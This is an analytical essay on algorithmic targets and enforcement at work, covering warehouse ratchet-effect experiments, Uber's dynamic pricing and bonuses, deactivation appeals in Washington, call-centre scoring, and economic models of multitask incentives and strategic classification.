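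Many workers get no bonus for beating a target. Amazon's warehouse workers don't, according to the Senate HELP Committee, and one of them said managers push anyone who reaches the target to "beat your best number". Extra output therefore earns these workers nothing and may lead to a higher target later, so a worker who cares only about pay does best to stay just above the current target.

The incentive changes again if the target follows a group's average. In a group of 200, one worker's extra unit raises the average by only 1/200 of a unit, and even the patient worker keeps more than 99% of her bonus. The loss falls on her colleagues, who all face the higher target. The group as a whole gains if everyone holds back, but each member gains by working as fast as she can. This gives slower workers a motive to pressure fast ones.

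### Do workers actually hold back?

Observers reported factory workers holding back output, and the pressure on them to do so, long before anyone modelled either. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) reviews accounts from Mathewson's in 1931 to Clawson's in 1980. Clawson wrote that employers always cut what they paid per piece once workers earned too much, that workers generally knew they could produce substantially more, and that some had to coerce others to keep output down. These accounts can't establish how much output was lost, because an observer rarely knows how much a worker could have produced.

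Laboratory experiments can measure how much workers hold back to avoid a cut in their pay rate. Cardella and Depew paid people by the piece for a simple task over two periods. Some had a fixed rate, and so no reason to hold back, which provided a baseline. Others knew that high output in the first period would cut their rate in the second. They held back when the cut depended on their own output, but hardly at all when it depended on their group's output, unless the group could talk beforehand. Holding back also made them less productive later, probably because they had practised less. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval also found substantial holding back, but it nearly disappeared when firms or workers had to compete.

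*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) reports the largest effect, from an experiment at a Canadian tree-planting firm. The planters did not know about the experiment. The manager normally fixes the price planters are paid per tree before planting starts. This time he told them that they would start at 16 cents, and that he would raise the price if they planted fewer trees in the first two or three days than on a similar piece of land. Output, adjusted for weather, fell by 19% overall, and the manager raised the price to 20 cents.

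Planters held back less where they had less time to benefit from a higher price, as the formula predicts. Output fell by 15% on a block that took about a week. On one scheduled for ten days, it fell by 571 trees a day, which Bellemare and Shearer give as 30% in one part of their paper and 39.6% in another. The 30% figure fits better with normal output of 1,821 trees a day on the matching land. Crew size may also explain some of the difference between the blocks, because the longer one had eight planters and the shorter one fifteen, and a small crew can agree to go slow more easily.

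Abeler and colleagues ran the test that most closely resembles Amazon's systems. The warehouse they studied logged every scan and had different target rates for 75 areas, and workers earned a weekly bonus based on their speed relative to those rates. Introducing the bonus, with fixed targets, had raised output by about 12.5%. The researchers then randomly divided 1,294 new workers into two groups. One group knew that each worker's targets for weeks 7 to 9 would be the average of her own speed in weeks 4 to 6 and the speed of experienced workers. The other group faced no such link in those weeks.

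The workers who could lower their own future targets slowed down by 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Abeler and colleagues calculated that workers who fully understood the scheme would have slowed by at least 5.5%. Turnover doesn't explain the difference, because their prediction already accounts for it. Abeler and colleagues measured how much less time workers, including those who left, spent on the job in the second three-week period than in the first, and used the resulting factor (δ = 0.913) in the prediction. In a second trial, with 1,447 workers over ten months, one group's speed set the next month's targets for everybody, and that group slowed by 1.0%.

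Abeler and colleagues conclude that most workers failed to see the incentive to hold back. A follow-up experiment, in which they gave 430 workers from the same warehouse an online task, supports this. When the bonus worked as it had in the first trial, 19% mentioned the advantage of holding back. When the instructions said that earnings in one round would be subtracted from earnings in the next, 44% did, and workers held back much more. The tree planters had also been told a simple rule, that slow work could bring a higher price, which may be why they reacted so strongly. The confusion saved the warehouse money, because it would have had to pay at least 30% more in bonuses to get the same effort from workers who understood the scheme.

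A higher target can be easier to reach than the old one, which is another reason why people may not hold back. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study based on annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found that firms raised targets after good results, but that managers then considered the new targets easier to reach. The same could be true of a picker who has learned a shorter route, if her target rises by less than her speed.

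Only the warehouse trials used algorithmic targets, in the broad sense that a fixed formula turned scan data into each worker's rate. None of these experiments tested a target set by a learned model. If workers don't notice how their pace affects a target that is just an average of two speeds, they will probably find it even harder to see how today's work affects a model's next prediction, so few may deliberately hold back under such systems. Workers could start holding back again if they share what they notice and one of them works out the rule.

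## How targets are enforced

Employers and platforms enforce targets by adjusting workers' pay, restricting their access to work or dismissing them. Workers know when they receive a warning or their account is closed, and they may be able to appeal. But when a platform lowers a worker's pay for the next trip, it gives no notice, and she may never learn whether her own record affected the rate.

### Uber's pay in the UK

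Uber used to pay its UK drivers by distance and time and take a fixed commission, first 20% of the fare and later 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, first in London. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It uses the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. The driver sees the pay before accepting the trip, but not the fare.

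Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the change in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, using Uber's records. UK law lets people request the data a company holds on them, and 258 drivers shared theirs through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They don't link payments to trips, so the researchers matched the two by time.

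| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's income per hour of trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Drivers' pay fell by 14% between the year before the change and the year after if waiting time counts as work, as a UK employment tribunal ruled it does, but by only 3% on Uber's narrower definition. Both figures are adjusted for inflation but not for costs such as fuel. Together they imply that the paid share of drivers' time fell from about 60% to 53%, so most of the loss came from longer waits between trips. Drivers at a workshop blamed these waits on the number of new drivers Uber had taken on.

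Uber's average share per trip stayed at 25%, as the company has said, but it now takes more than half of some fares and loses money on others. It also takes a larger share of expensive trips, so its income can rise while the average stays the same. If Uber takes 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £15.50 of the £50, or 31%. Its income per hour of trips rose by 38% between 2020–22 and 2023–24. That figure does not appear to be adjusted for inflation, which could account for about half of the rise.

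Among the 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years around the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Those who earned more had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered. Average hourly pay across all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues describe this 8% drop as larger than the one in the whole sample, but the drop they report for the whole sample is 14%.

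The claim that pay became less predictable is weaker. Binns and colleagues fitted models to each year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and tested how well the models predicted pay in later years. A perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. A model fitted to 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022, but one fitted to 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023, so drivers who relied on what they had learned before the change could have misjudged what a trip would pay. But a model fitted to 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024, so pay soon became predictable again. The −54 is also hard to trust, because a model fitted to 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023.

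The University of Oxford's press release *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) states that dynamic pricing led to lower earnings. The study itself makes a weaker claim, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and the researchers could not separate their effects from those of the pricing. The 258 drivers who volunteered, out of about 100,000 in the UK, may also have had more trouble with Uber than most.

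Uber said it did not recognise the figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It pointed out that UK drivers earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that each driver gets a weekly breakdown of what Uber and the driver received. Neither point contradicts the study. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours, and a weekly total doesn't show how Uber split each fare.

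### Bonuses for a number of trips

Uber's "quests" set explicit targets, unlike dynamic pricing. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) gives the example of a driver who will earn a bonus of between $50 and $200 for completing 100 rides in a week. Uber doesn't offer quests every week or to every driver, and the amounts differ between drivers. Lyft, its main US rival, has used bonuses to bring drivers back. In *The Game Behind the Gig Economy* (Bachmann, 2025), a driver reports that Lyft would offer her more than $100 if she hadn't logged on for a while.

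A quest pays nothing until it is complete, so the incentive to take another ride grows as the driver nears the target. Domingo, a driver Dubal met, had completed 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus. Averaged over the week's rides, the bonus was worth about a dollar a ride, but the last ride was worth $100 plus the fare. He waited 45 minutes for it in a busy area and suspected that Uber was giving rides to drivers further from their bonuses. Dubal recorded this suspicion 28 times between 2020 and 2022, and participants in a study of Indian platforms voiced it too.

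Uber would save money by delaying the last few rides before a bonus, and drivers can't check whether it does. But Domingo was waiting at ten at night, which may also explain the delay, and a driver will remember a long wait with $100 at stake better than an ordinary one. Similar accounts from other drivers don't prove that Uber delays rides, because every driver who chases a quest has to wait for a last ride. A fair test would compare waits for drivers one ride short of a bonus with waits for nearby drivers with no bonus to earn.

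Measurement errors can also cost workers a bonus. Amazon delivers many parcels through small contracting firms, whose bonuses depend partly on scores from cameras in their vans. Dubal describes cases in which the cameras penalised drivers because other cars had cut them off. The contractor then loses money it may depend on for repairs and wages.

### Different pay for the same work

Companies practise what Dubal calls "algorithmic wage discrimination" when they use detailed data and constantly changing formulas to pay people different hourly wages for broadly similar work. The term covers both the price of each job and the decision about who gets it, since a driver without a passenger earns nothing. Dubal has studied Uber and Lyft drivers since 2014, mainly in groups organising for better conditions around San Francisco. Members of these groups can describe well how drivers experience the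 system, but they are probably more likely than the average driver to be dissatisfied.

There is good evidence that drivers get different offers. The US radio station WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room saw nearly identical jobs at slightly different pay. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was working on matching trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour, to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

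The claim that Uber offers each driver the lowest pay it estimates they will accept is an inference. Dubal says only that firms "perhaps" do this. The brothers' experiment fits the claim, but the result would have been the same if Uber had been testing prices at random, or if the price had changed in the seconds between the two offers. The chief executive's remark shows that Uber wants to use drivers' behaviour, but not how much that behaviour affects pay.

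Outsiders find this hard to test because they would need many offers for similar trips, made at the same time to drivers with different histories. Chicago publishes one of the largest ride-hailing datasets, but it doesn't show which trips belong to the same driver, so *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) had to simulate plausible working days from it.

Hourly earnings can also differ when everyone is paid by the same formula. A study of more than a million Uber drivers, one of whose authors worked for Uber, found that men earned more per hour than women. It attributed the gap to experience, driving speed, and differences in surge pricing and waiting time. Dubal replies that Uber chose a pay structure that rewards these things, and so is responsible for the result. Her objection to unequal pay for similar work therefore doesn't depend on proof that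 the software sets pay individually. The choice of remedy does depend on it, because a ban on using personal data to set pay would end individual pricing but not the gap from driving speed.

### Job offers and status

Platforms can also reward a good record with status. Dubal lists Uber's "Pro" status, along with quests, as a tool for influencing where, when and for how long drivers work. Suppose a platform reserves its top tier for drivers who accept at least 85% of offers. A driver who has declined 15 of her last 100 offers risks losing her place if she declines another, however badly it pays.

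A suspected penalty can change how workers behave even if it doesn't exist. At a workshop held by Binns and colleagues, drivers suspected that Uber sent fewer trips to people who had just declined some. One said that a quiet spell after two refusals made him feel he should accept the next trip, even if it didn't suit him. He couldn't tell whether Uber was penalizing him or the evening was just slow, and he had no decision to appeal.

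Workers in India had similar doubts. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 drivers, couriers and home-service workers, and with 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. Some workers thought the app favoured people who worked long hours, while others thought it favoured newcomers. Many believed that people made the decisions and the app only carried them out, and one mentioned "a team in Bangalore". They were partly right, since people at the company choose the rules that the software applies.

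The most effective challenge to pay in Kumar and Narayanan's study was collective. Couriers in Delhi found that their pay had been cut while new recruits earned more for the same work. They and some couriers whose pay had not changed switched off their accounts and stopped taking orders until the company raised its rates.

### Deactivation and appeal

A platform deactivates a worker by suspending or closing their account, which ends their access to work. Low ratings, low acceptance rates, customer complaints and suspected rule-breaking can lead to deactivation. Kumar and Narayanan report that some Indian systems can end a worker's access automatically after a set number of infractions, with no clear way to appeal. One platform deactivated drivers when a customer complained about an accident, even if someone else had caused it.

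Automatic checks sometimes penalize workers who followed the rules and miss violations by others. Some Indian platforms ask workers for selfies to confirm their identity and uniform. One worker received a penalty for not wearing the company T-shirt, although he had it on in the photograph. Another said that a friend sometimes used his account and the check did not detect it. Workers who wanted to dispute a penalty often had to start with a chatbot, and one said it did not understand their problems. These accounts come from interviews, which can't show how common such errors are.

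The best evidence on what happens when drivers can appeal comes from the US state of Washington. Platforms there must notify drivers they deactivate and give them contact details for a support centre run by a drivers' union. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a union representative then interviews the driver, often in the driver's own language, and collects messages, earnings records and other evidence. The union's lawyers ask the company for its reasons and try to negotiate. If that fails, a panel that includes a neutral third party can make a binding decision.

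Between July 2021 and December 2023, 80% of the drivers who qualified for representation had their deactivations overturned. The union has helped more than 1,400 drivers return to work and recover about $3.5 million. Back pay is normally the driver's average daily earnings over the previous 12 weeks, multiplied by the days without access, plus 12% interest. A driver who had earned $12,600 in those 84 days and then lost access for 40 days would get $150 a day, or $6,000 before interest.

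The 80% covers only deactivations that drivers challenged, so it can't be used as an error rate for all deactivations. If a platform closed 1,000 accounts, 100 of the drivers appealed and 80 won, the number of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 80 to 980, even if every appeal reached the right result. Most cases also end in a settlement, and a company may reinstate a driver because arbitration would cost more. The figure also doesn't show how many of the original decisions software made by itself. It does show that many closures were reversed when challenged by someone who could ask for reasons and present evidence.

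Some drivers who lose their accounts also lose access to the earnings records they need to calculate back pay. Union staff copied figures from screenshots into spreadsheets and took two to three hours to prepare each report until Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a tool for this work.

### Warnings and dismissal at Amazon

Amazon's warehouses have managers on site, so enforcement there usually begins with a conversation. When software flags a gap between scans, a manager asks the worker to explain it. Workers call this "bridging" the dead time, according to Cheon and Erickson. If the manager accepts the explanation, such as a stopped conveyor, the worker is not penalized. If not, the manager can give a verbal warning and escalate it. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task meant "instant termination".

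Low rates lead to a similar conversation. A worker told Cheon and Erickson that his manager treated 99.6% of the expected rate as underperformance unless there was a good excuse. With an expected rate of 250 items an hour, that is one item short. The slowest 5% of workers may also face discipline.

In 2021, Amazon decided to average time off task over a longer period, but this changed only how the company calculates it. Managers still judged whether a worker's explanation was good enough, and they could still give a warning for one morning's idle time.

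Accounts differ on how far Amazon has automated dismissal. In a 2018 letter about a Baltimore warehouse, which The Verge reported on in 2019, a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. The letter shows that software could start a dismissal, but not how often a manager reviewed the case before the worker lost the job. Cheon and Erickson's interviews from 2021 and 2022 describe managers who listen to explanations and decide, though one worker's "instant termination" suggests they have less discretion in the worst cases.

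Lindsey Cameron, a professor at the Wharton business school, says in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that at some companies, which she doesn't name, an algorithm can fire people for missing a quota. She argues against such fixed limits and for a right of appeal. A manager who can only confirm that a worker was below the limit adds nothing to the software's calculation.

### Call scores and variable pay

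British call centres tie pay to scores that managers may not fully understand. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices recorded constantly, and this recording typically includes sentiment analysis.

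The representatives said that sentiment-related metrics can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For someone with a basic salary of £2,000 a month and a possible bonus of £200, that would be up to £80, or less than 4% of total pay. The effect would be much larger in a job where bonuses make up a third of pay. Because the 40% is a reported maximum, it can't be used to estimate what a typical agent loses.

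Some agents' scores fell without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and suppliers usually told them the software analysed only the technical content of a call, but many representatives doubted this. They suspected it also judged tone and might penalise certain accents or neurodivergent staff. An agent who doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether to speak differently or dispute the score.

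At some of the call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while at others they find this hard to arrange. Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the software where managers could correct its mistakes, which is evidence about how fair the system feels. They did not measure how often managers changed scores or whether the new scores were more accurate.

### Managers who change the record

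A manager can correct an error only if she knows something the software doesn't, or believes someone who does. The Amazon worker whose system recorded an hour of her work as a break said she was lucky to have a decent relationship with management. A colleague with the same error but a worse relationship might have received a warning. Some workers told Cheon and Erickson that managers used the tracking to watch particular people and give them a hard time.

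Managers have their own targets, which give them reasons to alter accurate records. According to one worker, Amazon managers "hide hours" to improve their throughput per hour, which is a team's total volume divided by its total hours. Suppose a team handles 12,000 items in 120 hours, or 100 an hour. If its manager records 20 of those hours under another activity, the figure rises to 120 although nobody has worked faster. This may spare the team some criticism for now, but if someone later uses the altered record to set a target, the workers will have to match a pace they never reached.

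Human review is more likely to change an outcome when the reviewer has evidence from outside the record, enough time to look at it, and no stake in the original decision. Washington's appeal panels come closest. A call-centre manager can listen to the recording, which is better evidence than the worker's explanation of a gap that an Amazon manager gets. But many of the managers in Pannini and Benassi's study had a limited understanding of the scoring and would struggle to spot any but obvious mistakes.

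The number of decisions that managers overturn is a poor measure of how carefully they review them, because a low number could mean either that the software is accurate or that the managers are careless. An employer could test this by adding decisions it knows are wrong, such as idle-time warnings from an hour when the conveyor was broken, and counting how many the managers cancel.

Timing also matters, because a manager can reject a mistaken warning before it harms the worker, whereas a deactivated driver loses income from the first day. Washington's back pay can replace that money months later, but the driver still has to cover rent and car payments in the meantime.

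## Why a target on one measure diverts effort

A target for scans could make a warehouse picker do her job worse even if the warehouse logged every scan correctly and its managers cancelled every mistaken warning. Her time and attention are limited, so she might spend less of them checking boxes for damage in order to scan more. Economists have studied how strongly an employer should reward the part of a job it can measure, and computer scientists have studied which combinations of measures make honest work the best way to get a high score.

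### When part of the job goes unmeasured

Many employees get a fixed wage even though their employer has a good measure of output and they would respond strongly to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a fixed wage can be best because a bonus also changes how workers divide their effort. This holds even for workers who don't mind risk. Economists had previously explained fixed wages by risk, because a bonus based on a noisy metric makes pay unpredictable and workers want extra money to accept that. One of the paper's examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder on basic skills, but they would also have a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

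In the model, a worker divides her effort between several tasks. The employer can't see the effort, only a metric for each task that equals the effort plus a random error, and for some tasks the error is so large that the metric is useless. Her pay is a base wage plus a fixed rate for each unit of the metric. She knows this formula and chooses how much effort to put into each task so as to make herself best off, given both her pay and the burden of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't dislike all work, so for a fixed wage they will do a certain amount and are willing to divide it as the employer asks.

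Suppose a packer puts in 40 units of effort an hour for a fixed wage, and her employer asks her to split them equally between speed and care. The value of her work is the product of the two, because a packer who breaks everything or packs nothing is no use. Her work is therefore worth 20 × 20 = 400. The employer then adds a bonus for speed, which it can measure perfectly. She now puts in 50 units, but all of them go to speed, because moving a unit from care to speed earns her money and takes no extra effort. The value of her work falls to 50 × 0 = 0. A smaller bonus would also reduce the value to 0, since any bonus is enough to make her move all her effort to speed.

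This extreme result needs two conditions. The tasks must draw on the same pool of effort, so that an extra unit is equally tiring whichever task she spends it on, and the unmeasured task must be essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive, because a homeowner can't easily measure a builder's attention to detail. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

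In most jobs a bonus for speed would take away only some of the care. Let d be the effort a worker withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit she puts into the measured one. Let v₁ and v₂ be what an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. Rewritten in these terms, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate is

b = (v₁ − dv₂) / (1 + rσ²k),

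where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the random error, and k is how much the bonus has to rise to get one more unit of effort. If the worker doesn't mind risk, r is 0 and only the top line matters. Suppose v₁ is 10p and v₂ is 8p. If each extra unit of speed displaces half a unit of care, the best rate is 6p. If it displaces 1.25 units, the best rate is zero. Sometimes d is negative, because doing one task makes the other easier. A picker who learns the layout of the shelves to save time may also pick fewer wrong items. With d at −0.25 the best rate is 12p, more than the extra speed is worth by itself.

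An employer can't determine d from its logs, because the logs never recorded the effort that workers stop making. It can measure how much a bonus raises the scan rate without knowing whether the bonus was worth paying.

The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits their theory but does not test it directly. Earlier studies found that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. The theory predicts this if part of a salesperson's job is to build goodwill that sales figures don't measure. Piece rates are also fairly rare in manufacturing, and employers who use them often monitor quality closely.

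Employers can also give easily measured tasks and harder-to-measure tasks to different workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if two identical workers put in different amounts of effort, the harder-working one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should get the rest. A warehouse could pay its pickers per scan and pay someone else a fixed wage to check their boxes. Safe lifting is harder to assign to someone else, because it is part of how a picker does her own job.

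Employers can also forbid activities that compete with the job, as offices do when they ban personal calls. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect the strictest rules where pay depends least on performance. Amazon's limits on idle time partly fit this pattern, since its warehouse workers get no bonus for beating a target. But the theory attributes weak rewards to poor measurement, and scans measure a stower's output fairly well.

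### Which scores reward honest work

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study how a worker divides a fixed amount of effort, such as the hours in a shift, between actions. The employer can't see the actions, only the recorded numbers they produce, called features. Each action adds to one or more features at a known rate, possibly with diminishing returns. A scoring rule turns the features into a score, and the worker chooses the actions that give her the highest score. The rule must be monotone, which means that raising a feature never lowers the score and that she can always increase the score by raising some feature.

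Suppose an hour of honest picking yields 100 scans and 98 items that an audit finds correct. An hour of a shortcut, such as grabbing whatever is nearest and scanning it, yields 180 scans and 60 correct items. The employer gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

| Weight on scans | Weight on correct items | Honest hour | Hour of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 180 |
| 1 | 2 | 296 | 300 |
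| 1 | 3 | 394 | 360 |
| 0 | 1 | 98 | 60 |

If only scans count, the shortcut always scores higher than honest work. If scans have weight a and correct items have weight b, honest work scores higher when 100a + 98b is more than 180a + 60b. This simplifies to 38b being more than 80a, so b must be more than about 2.1 times a. The employer could also ignore scans altogether, but they cost almost nothing to collect, while audits take someone's time.

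Suppose pickers can also leave heavy items to their colleagues, which yields 130 scans and 127 correct items an hour. Honest picking yields less of both features, so no choice of weights can make it score higher. A picker who avoids heavy items can match an hour of honest work on both features in about 46 minutes and use the other 14 to raise her score further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some monotone rule can induce the desired effort exactly when the worker can't swap that effort for a smaller amount of other effort without lowering any feature. The swap may involve several actions at once, as in their example of a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both marks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster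 than studying does, but replacing an hour of study takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who weights the two marks equally can therefore still get the student to study. If cheating and copying added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough, and no monotone grading scheme could get the student to study.

They also prove that if any monotone rule can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. So an employer who can't find weights that work won't solve the problem by feeding the same features into a more sophisticated model. The employer needs either a new feature, such as the weight of the items each picker moves, or a rule that sometimes penalises a higher number, like the one against very fast scans in Amazon's French warehouses.

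Some actions, such as safe lifting, are not recorded by any feature. Suppose a picker who bends her knees and gets help with heavy boxes manages 85 scans and 83 correct items an hour, while one who doesn't manages 100 and 98. The safe picker's score is lower by 15a + 15b, which is a loss for any positive weights. Raising the weight on correct items stopped the shortcut, but it makes this loss bigger.

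A fixed target can leave her time to lift safely, because she gains nothing from further scans once she reaches it. If the target is 85 scans an hour, she can lift safely all day. At 95 she has to work at the faster pace for 40 minutes of each hour and can lift safely for the other 20, and at 100 she can't lift safely at all.

The worker in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model cares only about her score, but a real picker also cares about her back. If she earns 1p for a scan and 3p for a correct item, she loses 60p an hour by lifting safely, and she may well think that is worth it. At ten times those rates, she would lose £6 an hour. In this case, both models support keeping rewards weak if the features leave out something important.

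### Gaming and improvement

A target also sorts workers into those who pass and those who fail, a task that computer scientists call classification. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when people know the rule and change their features to pass. Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because the number predicts success in class. Parents who find this out can fill the attic with books nobody reads. In the model, each person changes her features if passing is worth more to her than what she gives up to make the change, but the change doesn't affect whether she deserves to pass.

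Suppose a warehouse wants to give a £20 bonus to pickers whose real rate is at least 95 items an hour. Any picker can inflate her recorded rate, but each extra item takes effort and worry that she values at £4, so she will add up to five items to get the bonus. If the target is 95, everyone with a real rate of at least 90 gets it. In the model, the employer solves this by raising the target to 100, which only pickers with a real rate of 95 or more find worth reaching. The bonus then goes to the right people, but a picker with a real rate of 96 has to inflate her rate by four items, at £16 worth of effort and worry, to collect a £20 bonus she already deserved.

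The higher target is a mistake if the pickers were improving. Suppose the £4 is the cost of learning the layout of the shelves well enough to pick one more item an hour. With a target of 95, pickers who started at 90 would really improve to 95, as the employer wanted. With a target of 100, they would not try, and the employer would lose that improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a single feature. When responses can bring real improvement, the best threshold is no higher than it would be for an employer who treats every response as gaming, and no lower than it would be for one who ignores responses.

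Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. Spammers fit their assumption well, since a spammer who rewrites a message to get past a filter is still sending spam. Workers who respond to a target may be gaming the measure or actually improving their work.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. A rule produces improvement if people's responses to it raise the thing the employer values, on average, above what it would have been without the rule. It produces gaming if they raise only the score. For example, a software company might favour job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who do more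 of it improve. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions are gaming. The company's data could look the same in both cases, because skill and contributions are correlated either way.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably produces improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome. The features in the score don't have to be causes themselves, though. A good audit result doesn't make a picker careful, but rewarding it will make her check the boxes for mistakes if that is the easiest way to get one. The effect of the reward depends on which response is easiest for the worker, and the employer's past records may not show that.

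An employer can learn from how workers respond to a target. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) looks at decision-makers who don't know at first which features affect the outcome, and treats people's responses as a kind of experiment for finding out. If a warehouse starts to reward short gaps between scans, and the gaps shrink while customers return as many wrong items as before, shorter gaps probably don't make orders more accurate. The warehouse learns this only because it tracks returns separately and doesn't use them to score pickers.

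Whether an action counts as gaming also depends on whose goals define the outcome. Miller and colleagues define gaming from the decision-maker's side, but they note that the word carries a moral judgement and that people can have legitimate reasons to influence how a system rates them. A picker who saves a quick scan for the middle of a toilet break, so that no long gap appears in the log, is gaming by their definition. Her employer may object, but she has not harmed its customers.

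### Do workers respond as the models assume?

Most of these models assume that workers know the rule, calculate the best response and carry it out exactly. In a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) considers it far from realistic to assume full knowledge of the rule. The British call-centre agents who don't know what their scoring software checks for are an example.

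Hardt and colleagues, like Kleinberg and Raghavan, doubt that hiding a rule prevents gaming for long, because people can infer the rule from the decisions it produces. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Secrecy also makes people's responses harder to predict, and Podimata describes research in which an employer that hides its rule can make more errors than one that publishes it.

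Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, compare the standard assumptions about how people behave near a cut-off with what they do. Under those assumptions, everyone for whom reaching the cut-off is worth the effort moves exactly to it, and everyone else stays put. Pickers with a target of 95 would pile up at 95, and nobody would record a rate of 93. Jagadeesan and colleagues found no such pattern in American credit scores from 2003, although lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for their best loans. Restaurants' average ratings on the review site Yelp also don't cluster at the points where Yelp rounds them up to the next half star. The credit data is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders may use other information and different cut-offs.

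In New York's high school exit exams, unusually many pupils scored at or just above the pass mark, because the teachers who graded the papers lifted some of them over it. This pattern disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Teachers knew the pass mark and could choose an exact score, which pupils couldn't do by studying. Workers also differ in how precisely they can control their metrics. A nurse who can see a clock can end a call just before the 15-minute limit, so many calls would probably end there, but a picker whose weekly rate rises and falls with her routes can't aim for exactly 95.

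Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest a model in which each person aims at a slightly wrong cut-off. An employer who uses this model sets a lower threshold than one who expects perfect gaming. This matters to honest workers because the standard assumptions lead to rules that place some of the heaviest burdens on people who deserve to pass, like the picker who spent £16 to collect her bonus.

Workers also differ in how much they gain from the shortcut. Suppose an experienced picker can use it to get 220 scans and 70 correct items an hour, and her honest rate is the same as everyone else's. The weight on correct items then has to be more than 4.3 times the weight on scans to keep her honest, compared with 2.1 times for her colleagues. At a ratio of three, most of the team would work honestly while she took the shortcut and topped the leaderboard. If her employer then held her up as an example,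 it would be teaching the others to take the shortcut too.

People don't always notice an incentive. In the warehouse trials of the ratchet effect, workers hardly slowed down, even though doing so would have earned them easier targets. A shortcut will probably spread if a colleague can demonstrate it in a minute, but it may go unused for a long time if finding it takes careful calculation.

The assumption about motives is harder to correct. *Monitoring Motivation and Management*, by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, describes the usual economic view, in which employees are "rational cheaters" who shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose, and notes that many human resources practitioners are sceptical of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom more generously assume that workers will do a certain amount for a fixed wage, but they treat that amount as constant, although monitoring could reduce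 it.

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins, and checked and penalised mistakes for some of them. The checks improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh, but they made students substantially less punctual whether the penalties were harsh or mild. Diverted effort is a poor explanation for this, because arriving on time takes little effort away from identifying coins. It seems more likely that the students felt less obliged to an employer who checked up on them. The checks didn't affect theft, however, and about 10% of the students stole. The job was short, and the students had less to lose than people who depend on their wages.

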